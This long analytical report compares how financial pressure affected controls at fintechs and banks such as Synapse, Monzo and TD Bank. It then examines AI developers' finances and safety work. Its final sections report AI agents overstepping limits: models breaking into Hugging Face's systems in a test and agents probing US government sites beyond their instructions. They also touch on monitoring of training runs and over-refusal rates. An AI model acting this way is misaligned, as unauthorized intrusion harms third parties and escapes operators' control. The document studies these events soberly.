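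### How Synapse lost track of its customers' money

Synapse, a Californian start-up, connected financial apps with banks. Yotta, a savings app, wasn't a bank, though a customer might have thought it was. Evolve, a bank in Tennessee and Arkansas, held Yotta customers' money, and Synapse kept the records of how much belonged to each customer.

In 2023, Synapse began moving many customers' deposits from Evolve to its own brokerage and then to other banks, according to the *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) filed by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. Evolve still handled those customers' debit cards and incoming transfers, while Lineage, another bank, handled outgoing transfers. One person's money could therefore pass through four institutions, and Synapse was responsible for tracking it.

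By September 2023 at the latest, Synapse and Evolve both knew that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than it should, but each blamed the other. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024 and found a buyer, but the buyer insisted that the two companies fill the gap first, and they couldn't agree on how. On May 11, Synapse failed to maintain Evolve's access to the online records of customers' balances. Evolve froze the accounts the same day, and Lineage stopped processing transactions too. Customers couldn't withdraw their savings or receive their wages, and some told the CFPB that they couldn't afford food or rent.

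Deposit insurance didn't help, because it pays out when a bank fails, and none of the banks had failed.

Nobody has established how much customer money was missing. In June 2024 the bankruptcy trustee, Jelena McWilliams, reported a gap of $85 million, according to Banking Dive. The CFPB later cited $60 million to $90 million. *CFPB Allocates $46 Million To Synapse/Evolve Victims In First-Ever Fintech Bailout* (Mikula, 2025) cites other court figures, which show that customers were owed about $265 million and banks held $219 million. That would leave $46 million missing.

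By January 2025 the banks had returned more than $192 million, about 72% of the $265 million, according to the trustee's report, published by her law firm (Cravath, 2025). The losses were very uneven. Fortune (2025) describes a Yotta customer who learned that she would get back just $500. In a survey by Yotta, 13,300 customers reported balances totalling $59 million and expected only $11 million from Evolve (Yotta's *Payment Processing Status Page*). The survey may exaggerate the typical loss, because Yotta was in a dispute with Evolve and customers with the biggest losses had the most reason to reply.

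In November 2025 the CFPB set aside $46.2 million for the victims from a fund of penalties from other cases. This was nearly all the money available in the fund, which had held $47.3 million two months earlier (CFPB, 2026). But in May 2026, two years after the freeze, California's financial regulator was still telling Yotta customers to check a federal website for updates (DFPI, *Notice to California Yotta Technologies Inc. Customers*, 2026).

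A shortage of money probably made the harm worse, but it doesn't seem to have caused the problem. Emails that Mikula quotes show Evolve and Synapse discussing mismatches of hundreds of millions of dollars in November 2022, well before Synapse laid off 40% of its staff in October 2023. When Synapse ran out of money, it dismissed its last employees within two weeks of the freeze, which left the banks to reconstruct the records. A profitable company could have kept the accounts open while it corrected equally bad records.

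Evolve was an established, regulated bank, and it kept processing customers' money for months after it knew about the gap. Its auditors gave it clean reports for every year from 2021 to 2024.

### Monzo and N26

Monzo, a British app-based bank, grew from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later. *Final Notice* (2025), from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, describes how the bank's controls fell behind.

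The FCA warned Monzo in December 2017 that it was learning too little about how new customers planned to use their accounts. Monzo's staff repeated the warning in 2018 and 2019, and one internal report called the practice a "regulatory breach." Monzo didn't start collecting this information before August 2020. It wanted people to be able to open accounts quickly, with as little "friction" as possible.

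In early 2019 Monzo also stopped requiring new customers to pass an address check, having concluded that the check was a poor guide to who would commit crimes. But in its own data, 47% of customers it considered higher-risk had failed the check, compared with about 20% of customers overall. Some people then opened accounts using Buckingham Palace or 10 Downing Street as their address, and Monzo advertised that it didn't verify addresses.

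In August 2020, at the FCA's request, Monzo agreed not to open accounts for high-risk customers. By June 2022 it had opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the restrictions. The FCA lifted the restrictions in February 2025 and fined Monzo £21.1 million the same year. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Monzo's chief executive said the problems were "firmly in the past."

Monzo was losing money throughout this period, but it dropped the address check when investors were eager to fund it. They valued it at about £2 billion in June 2019, but a year later it had to accept a lower valuation of roughly £1.25 billion to raise money. Within weeks it brought back the address check and began screening applicants against a national fraud database, which its own test in 2018 had shown would be useful. Its controls therefore improved just after funding became scarcer. The most likely reason for the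 improvement is that the FCA had raised concerns that June.

The German regulator, BaFin, went further with N26, another loss-making app-based bank. In October 2021 it limited N26 to 50,000 new customers a month. BaFin's *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021) attributes the bank's weak risk management to its "substantial growth" and says the limit would let N26 put more resources into checking customers and reporting suspicious transactions. BaFin had already fined N26 €4.25 million for filing many such reports late. N26 raised about $900 million from investors in the month BaFin imposed the limit, so it wasn't short of money.

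BaFin lifted its cap on N26's growth in June 2024, after N26 had spent more than €100 million on compliance in two years (Sifted's *N26 growth limits lifted by German financial regulator*, 2024). N26 was soon signing up more than 200,000 customers a month (Finextra's *Lifting of BaFin restrictions boosts growth at N26*), so the cap had probably been a serious constraint.

In December 2025 BaFin imposed new restrictions on N26 and appointed another monitor, after an audit the previous year had found serious deficiencies, particularly in how the bank managed risk and complaints (Bloomberg's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025)). N26 made its first annual profit, of €1.6 million, in 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *N26 will Kundenzahl bis 2030 mindestens verdoppeln* (2026).

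### Profitable banks with bad controls

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, made about $23 billion in 2015. Its managers had set sales targets that many employees couldn't meet honestly, so employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. A review of 165 million accounts opened between 2009 and 2016 found that up to 3.5 million, or about 2%, might have been unauthorized. The bank paid $3 billion in 2020 to settle criminal and civil investigations.

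Wells Fargo had told investors that the number of products each customer held was evidence of its success. The pressure to keep that number up resembles the pressure from earnings targets that researchers have linked to workplace injuries. It also resembles a start-up's need to show growth before a funding round, although the bank didn't need to raise money to survive.

In October 2024, TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank that earns billions of dollars a year, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. It and its parent agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, executives had insisted on a "flat cost paradigm," in which budgets shouldn't rise from year to year, even as the bank's profits and risks grew. Between 2018 and 2024 its automated system failed to monitor 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18 trillion. Three criminal networks moved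 more than $670 million through its accounts.

TD saved on controls because its managers treated them as a cost to hold down. It could easily have paid for better monitoring, so a shortage of money can't explain its failure.

Like the Boeing and BP disasters, these two cases can't show how often profitable companies fail. British enforcement provides slightly broader evidence. According to the FCA, Monzo's fine was the tenth it had imposed on a bank in four years for weak controls on financial crime. Established banks received several of the others, including a £107.8 million fine for Santander's British bank in 2022. But nobody has published a rate of such failures per customer for start-ups and established banks, so only the pandemic-loan study compares the two groups systematically.

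### Losses, growth or light regulation?

| Company | Losing money | Growing fast | Lightly regulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fintech pandemic lenders | No, the fees were large | Yes | Varied |
| Synapse | Ran out of money | No, but moving deposits to new banks | Yes |
| Monzo, 2018–20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| N26, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starling, 2021–23 | No | Yes | No |
| Wells Fargo | No | No | No |
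| TD Bank | No | No | No |

Starling is the most useful comparison for Monzo. It is also a British app-based bank, and it grew from 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. Like Monzo, it accepted a ban on opening accounts for high-risk customers and broke it, opening more than 54,000 such accounts between 2021 and 2023. The FCA fined it £29 million. But Starling was already profitable by then, so a bank can fail in this way without making losses.

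Fast growth can weaken controls even at a company that means to keep them strong. Monzo's customer numbers grew by an average of 77% a year between February 2018 and February 2022. If a bank growing at that rate has just enough investigators for the customers it had a year ago, it is 44% short of the number it needs now. A bank growing by 3% a year with the same delay is 3% short.

A delay in building controls doesn't explain all of Monzo's failures, though, because the bank chose to remove the address check and advertised that it didn't have one. Quick sign-up was part of what it was selling. The pandemic lenders with the most suspicious loans in 2020 didn't improve with time. They lent more in 2021, and a larger share of their loans looked suspicious.

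Light regulation explains the problems at Synapse best. If Synapse had been a bank, supervisors would have examined its records directly. Light regulation can't explain the problems at Monzo or N26, which both had full banking licenses. But their regulators eventually noticed the problems and had the power to restrict the two banks. At Synapse, the first effective intervention came after customers' money was already missing.

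Fast growth therefore fits the start-ups' neglect of controls better than losses do, but the two are connected. In early 2018 Monzo had annual revenue of only £2.7 million. Investors were backing it for the customers it might gain later, so slowing down to check new customers more carefully would have threatened its next funding round. A start-up with patient investors might have grown more slowly. Monzo's losses could therefore have mattered indirectly, by making it rely on investors who wanted growth, even though it had enough cash to pay for the checks.

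Regulators have responded to fast-growing and slow-growing banks in much the same way. The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets at about $1.95 trillion from 2018 until 2025, and another American regulator capped those of TD's US retail banks at $434 billion. Both banks were making billions, so these limits differed from capital rules that tighten as a bank weakens.

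## How are the leading AI developers financed, and what have they promised investors?

OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, and both have relied on investors to pay for their growth. Their main American rivals belong to companies with other businesses. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is part of the rocket company SpaceX. Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for AI out of profits from advertising and software. The six companies differ in how much they lose, how long their money would last and how far their value depends on AI they have yet to build.

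### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but fell from about $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue.

The adjusted figure excludes the shares that OpenAI gives its staff. These cost another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), and bring the operating loss to $13.5 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, uses the higher figure.

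OpenAI's revenue growth then stalled. In *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below OpenAI's target. Annualized revenue extends a recent period's sales over a year, and companies can calculate it in different ways. In September OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month before. The earlier figure could be the sort of exaggeration that theories of staged financing predict, or just a bad forecast.

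OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, more than it had planned. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI can spend all of that, the money would last nearly three years at the current rate.

OpenAI is having trouble raising more money. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, secured about $11 billion and given investors more time to commit, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

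OpenAI is asking for less than it first hoped, but this isn't a down round. It could face one when it lists its shares, which it now plans to do in the first half of 2027. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that stock-market investors would probably value OpenAI far below $1.25 trillion, because Anthropic has more revenue and much smaller losses. This is one commentator's guess, but if it's right, OpenAI has only a few months to show investors better sales or a better model.

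### Anthropic's profit and loss

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, takes these figures from the company's amended S-1, the document companies file with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. The donation charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

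Without the donation charges and stock pay, Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%, compared with OpenAI's adjusted loss of $10.9 billion. With stock pay included, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion and Anthropic lost $567 million.

Their revenues are harder to compare because Anthropic counts all the money from sales through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This difference exaggerates Anthropic's lead in revenue but should have little effect on its losses, because Anthropic would also have to count the partners' share as a cost.

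In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of $693 million. Most of the difference came from revaluing its convertible notes. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the notes have in effect already become shares, and that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the same six months. By his count, it had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion.

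### How much the listing raised

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. News outlets report different totals for the money raised because they count different sales.

| Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $64.4 billion | The shares first on offer, at the top of the original price range |
| $79.4 billion | New shares that Anthropic sold at the final price |
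| $81.3 billion | Those new shares, plus shares sold by existing holders |
| $107 billion | All the shares sold in the listing, plus a separate private sale of $26 billion |

*Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the third figure, rounded to $81 billion, and Pejic gives the fourth. Existing shareholders kept the roughly $2 billion from selling their own shares, so Anthropic received about $105 billion before fees. The total could still rise if the banks that ran the sale use their option to buy more shares. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June listing, and the total rose to $85.7 billion after its banks did this, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

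### Turning a forecast into a fixed bill

AI developers need enormous amounts of computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange it years before knowing what its revenue will be. If Anthropic arranges too little, it may lose customers to rivals, and if too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said the company plans for a slow-growth scenario, with only about a one-in-ten chance of doing worse, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

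Anthropic's spending commitments grew while it was preparing to go public. The first version of its S-1, on October 26, showed commitments of up to $750 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The total was $895.4 billion in the version a week later and $900.9 billion by November 10. Nearly all of it is for compute and the associated buildings and equipment.

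Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the minimum payments to three suppliers:

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

If Anthropic uses less than the minimum in its Google or Amazon contract, it must pay the difference. It can't cancel the Amazon contract unless Amazon seriously breaks it. It can cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft fails to deliver the capacity, but not because demand falls.

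Anthropic's customers have much more freedom. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, equal to 15% of the $70.7 billion it must pay in the year to September 2027.

To see how this affects the cost of a delay, suppose an AI developer expects a new model to bring in $45 billion next year. It can reserve the compute for $20 billion or rent it as needed at a 50% higher price. If the model is a year late, the developer will earn only $18 billion from its older models and need 40% as much compute.

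| Billions of dollars | Model on time | Model a year late |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 45 | 18 |
| Compute reserved in advance | 20 | 20 |
| Compute rented when needed | 30 | 12 |
| Other costs | 5 | 5 |
| Profit with reserved compute | 20 | −7 |
| Profit with rented compute | 10 | 1 |

Reserving the compute doubles the profit if the model arrives on time, but turns a small profit into a loss if it's late. Each month of delay costs the developer $2.25 billion in revenue. With rented compute, it saves $1.5 billion a month by renting less, so the net cost is $0.75 billion. Reserving the compute therefore makes a delay three times as expensive, whether the cause is a technical problem or a decision to test for longer. But the developer could use the idle computers for safety tests at no extra cost.

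Anthropic's real contracts are much larger. It expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to come due by the end of 2030. The first year accounts for $70.7 billion, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after that. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by almost 75% to pay for the compute. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, that would take less than six months, but OpenAI's recent results show that growth can stop suddenly. Anthropic told investors in the S-1, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

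These commitments explain why people disagree about how financially secure Anthropic is. Mowshowitz calls it profitable and notes that it has spent little of its investors' money. Ortutay reports that it had ample cash before the listing but would probably run through it quickly without raising more. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz is describing what Anthropic has already spent and Ortutay is describing what it has agreed to spend.

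OpenAI hasn't yet published an S-1, so its commitments are less clear. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

### What investors expect

Anthropic has done better than its earlier forecasts. In 2025 it told investors that annual revenue could reach $70 billion by 2028, according to Fortune (2025), and by the third quarter of 2026 its revenue had nearly reached that annual pace. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that the company forecast an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026. The actual figure was $974 million.

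Investors have raised their expectations accordingly. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst cites projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. The analyst thought Anthropic would need both that revenue and an increase in margins from about 44% to 70% to justify a reported target valuation of $2 trillion. The actual valuation was a quarter lower, but still about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue.

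Part of that price is for AI that doesn't exist yet. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Investors also seem to react to signs of new capabilities. Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to December 1, which Pejic attributes partly to news that its models might have broken some encryption standards. The shares also joined a major stock-market index at that time, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the encryption news.

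Even so, Anthropic is very different from a robotaxi start-up with no customers. If its models stopped improving, it would still have a product that businesses pay billions of dollars for. But it might not keep those customers for long if its rivals' models continued to improve.

### SpaceX and the profitable incumbents

SpaceX's AI division has lost more money than it has made, according to Ortutay. However, The State of AI describes a deal in which SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic, a direct competitor, reportedly for about $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) through 2029. SpaceX also has its rocket and satellite businesses and the money from its listing.

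Google, Microsoft and Meta come closest to being profitable incumbents, since all three were making large profits before the current AI boom. Pejic thinks Google is in the strongest position because it designs its own chips, runs its own data centers and can put its models into products that people already use. If one of its models were a year late, Google would still earn money from search advertising.

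But the incumbents also have a financial interest in Anthropic. Google and Amazon are its largest backers, and both sell it compute, as does Microsoft. Amazon's net income of $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion in pre-tax gains from outside its ordinary operations, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon would have been profitable without these gains, but a fall in Anthropic's value could wipe out much of its reported profit in a quarter. A profitable company can therefore benefit from a start-up's rapid growth without itself losing money on AI.

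### Who can overrule the investors?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This status legally allows directors to delay a profitable model but doesn't require them to. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

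Anthropic also has several kinds of shares, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes:

| Holder | Voting power | Financial rights of these shares |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| Company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
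| Public shareholders | One vote per share | Yes |
| Business partners, mainly | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| Employees | Limited matters only | None |

The public shareholders couldn't replace the board even if they all voted together. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, but the founders stand to make billions of dollars from ordinary shares. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree with them. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not one with a special focus on AI safety.

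OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. The foundation also owned about a quarter of the company when the structure took effect so, unlike Anthropic's trustees, it has more money to give away when the company's share price rises.

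A board's formal control may not be enough to enforce its decisions in a crisis. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Unlike Microsoft's founders, those of Meta and of Google's parent, Alphabet, control most of the votes, so other shareholders can't easily overrule them.

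Investors without votes can still refuse to provide more money. OpenAI is trying to raise money now, so investors have more influence over it than over Anthropic, which has just raised $105 billion. Compute contracts also remain binding no matter who controls the board. If Anthropic's trust appointed directors who delayed a model for a year, the company would still owe its suppliers the same minimum payments.

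### Losses, runway and valuation at each company

| Company | Losing money now | Short runway | Valuation rests on an undelivered capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, heavily | No, but it is struggling to raise more | Mostly |
| Anthropic | Slightly, after a profitable quarter | No, but its fixed payments are rising | Mostly, though its sales are large |
| SpaceX | Its AI division is | No | Partly |
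| Google, Microsoft and Meta | No | No | Partly |

The last column is a judgment, because nobody can say exactly how much of a share price comes from products that don't exist yet. None of these companies is close to running out of money, as Starsky was when its funding round fell through. OpenAI is the most like a cash-poor start-up, with heavy losses and reluctant investors, but it may have enough money for almost three years.

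Anthropic made a profit in the second quarter and a loss in the third, but its valuation depended on future AI in both. A regulator who watched only for operating losses would have started paying attention to Anthropic in the third quarter, when its revenue was higher than ever and its cash was more than 200 times the loss.

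## Do AI developers under more financial pressure do less safety work?

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors far more than Google and Meta. If financial pressure reduces safety work, we would expect OpenAI and Anthropic to do less of it than Google and Meta, and each company to do less when its own finances tighten. Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, monitoring it during training, and delaying its release until its safeguards are ready.

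### How the companies score

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer edition uses evidence collected up to June 3 to compare nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders can test a model before its release and whether employees can safely report problems.

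Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Finances | Score | Grade | Previous grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Close to breaking even | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
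| OpenAI | Heavy losses | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Very profitable parent | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Very profitable | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| xAI | Loses money inside SpaceX | 0.65 | F | D |

One passage in the index lists OpenAI's grade as a C+, but the company's score is just below the 2.3 points needed for that grade. Its drop from a C+ may therefore be very small.

OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 2.47, compared with 1.67 for Google and Meta, which is the opposite of what we would expect if financial pressure reduced safety work. But this compares only four companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic would take the top two places one time in six even if finances had nothing to do with the scores.

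xAI seems to fit the claim better. The reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and nothing in its rules connected a dangerous test result to a decision about releasing the model. But its grade fell from D to F after SpaceX bought it in February 2026, when its money worries should have eased. xAI also failed to complete the institute's survey for the first time, so part of the fall may reflect less disclosure.

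The other four companies don't show a clear pattern either. Z.ai, a Chinese start-up, scored 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to a large and profitable group, scored 0.87. DeepSeek scored 0.47, and the French start-up Mistral came last with 0.33. Start-ups are at both the top and the bottom of the list.

OpenAI loses much more money than Anthropic and has a lower score, which supports the claim. However, Anthropic also came first in the previous edition, when it was still losing money.

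### What the grades reward

The index mostly measures what companies publish. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. A company that does careful work in private would score badly on these.

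Leaving out the information-sharing area doesn't change the order of the five American companies. But the gap between OpenAI and Google is small and comes only from safety frameworks, governance, and plans for controlling extremely capable AI. The two companies have the same grades for risk assessment and current harms, which are probably closer to what most people mean by safety. The governance area includes a company's legal structure, so it favors companies like Anthropic that were set up with a public mission.

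Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that when four models were tested under identical conditions, the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on Google's and xAI's didn't. This matches the order in the index, although one model per company is a small sample. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst at behaving safely as agents, which suggests that how a company distributes its models matters too.

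### OpenAI's shorter tests

The best-known evidence for the claim concerns how long OpenAI tested its models. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI admitted the launch was stressful but denied cutting corners.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models. Some had six months to test GPT-4, which was released in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That could be true, because a computer can run tests in an afternoon that once took people weeks. But the newspaper also reported that one tester found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months.

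OpenAI was losing billions of dollars at the time, but it wasn't about to run out of money. It had announced a $40 billion funding round less than two weeks before the second report. The people who spoke to the *Financial Times* blamed competition, which would also push a profitable company to launch early.

### Weaker promises to pause

An AI developer's published safety framework sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before use or release. In its 2023 framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors are doing.

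Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told *Time* that Anthropic stopping on its own wouldn't help anyone if competitors carried on. Anthropic also had a financial reason to drop its promise to pause, since it could lose customers during a pause. But it raised $30 billion in the same month, so it was less pressed for cash than when it made the promise. The new framework also provides for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still judged the framework the most detailed in the industry.

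Profitable companies weakened their promises too. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, that Meta had also retreated, and that OpenAI had allowed itself to relax its requirements if competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. Since all four companies retreated, losses can't be the main explanation. Competition is a better one, because any company that stopped alone would fall behind.

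A weaker promise doesn't necessarily lead to less caution. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training within months of the index's publication.

### "Time-discounted revenue"

In early December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's "North Star." Yildirim (2026) explains in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* that this means the present value of OpenAI's expected future revenue. Brockman asked staff to consider a project's direct effect on revenue before starting it, and to plan most projects over about six months instead of two years.

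Suppose OpenAI values $1 now as much as $1.50 in a year. Sales of $100 million in six months would then be worth about $82 million today, and the same sales in two years about $44 million. A better system for catching dangerous behavior might bring in no sales, so by this measure it would be worth nothing however soon it was ready, unless someone estimated the sales that an accident would have cost. If an accident would cost $2 billion in sales, and the system made it five percentage points less likely, the system would be worth $100 million.

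The memo is good evidence that financial pressure affects how OpenAI chooses projects. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) says the memo came on the same day as the report of OpenAI's stalled revenue. Brockman himself connected the memo to the scrutiny that a stock-market listing would bring.

It is weaker evidence about safety. Neither Yildirim nor Constantin describes any cut to safety work, and OpenAI says it will keep making some long-term bets, such as developing drugs. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Brockman also told staff to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission." The number of people and computers OpenAI's safety teams have six months from now would be more informative.

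### Pauses at companies that were losing money

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from the summer and autumn of 2026, when OpenAI repeatedly slowed down while losing billions.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test |
| July and August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks |
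| August 7 | OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because of its hacking abilities |
| Around September 1 | Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training of its latest models again |
| September 28 | OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 23 | OpenAI said it had resumed training |

The first pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold after the two weeks ended. It also admitted that it had not been monitoring all the training runs in which models could use tools. Its new monitoring system needs about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

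OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because its safety framework required it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). So the framework still constrained OpenAI to some extent, even after the changes that the reviewers criticized.

OpenAI began the second pause within hours of disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Days later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes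 frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

These decisions cost money, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI is expected to burn $15 million about every three hours this year. Delaying new models probably cost far more than the investigation.

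OpenAI could afford to wait. The second pause lasted at most about four weeks, in which it would spend about $3.5 billion more than it earned, or less than 3% of the money it reportedly has. A start-up with six months of cash left would use up about 15% of it in the same time. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a company with heavy losses can slow down, but they don't show what such a company would do if it were close to running out of money.

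Both companies also paused only after something had gone wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) that the slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Why OpenAI put off its listing

In September 2026 Altman said that listing OpenAI's shares now would be "ill-advised." He wanted OpenAI to be free to make decisions that weren't obviously good for its shareholders. This suggests that financial pressure isn't all that matters, because a company losing billions would otherwise have been eager to sell shares.

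But OpenAI also had a financial reason to wait. Yildirim says the *Wall Street Journal* reported in May that OpenAI's finance chief was worried about missed targets and large spending commitments, and links this to a private suggestion that the company should wait until 2027. A company with disappointing sales might get a low price for its shares. Concern about safety is a more flattering reason for delay, though Altman could have had both reasons.

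The timing is some evidence that deadlines matter more than losses. OpenAI stressed caution in September, when it was putting off its listing, and short-term revenue in December, when the listing was getting close. It was losing a lot of money in both months. However, its sales had also stalled in between, so we can't tell whether the approaching listing or the stalled sales led to the memo.

Anthropic was closer to going public than OpenAI and had much smaller losses, yet it moved the other way on safeguards that interrupt users' requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports Anthropic's statement that updated versions of its models would interrupt 85% fewer medical and biology questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions. Customers had complained that the models refused too many legitimate requests. OpenAI,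 by contrast, warned that Astra's safeguards might wrongly stop some users' work.

Fewer interruptions don't necessarily make a model more dangerous. If 90 out of every 100 interrupted questions were harmless, Anthropic could remove 85 of the interruptions and still catch every dangerous question. To tell whether it did, we would need to know how many dangerous questions got through before and after the change.

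### Beliefs, competition and government

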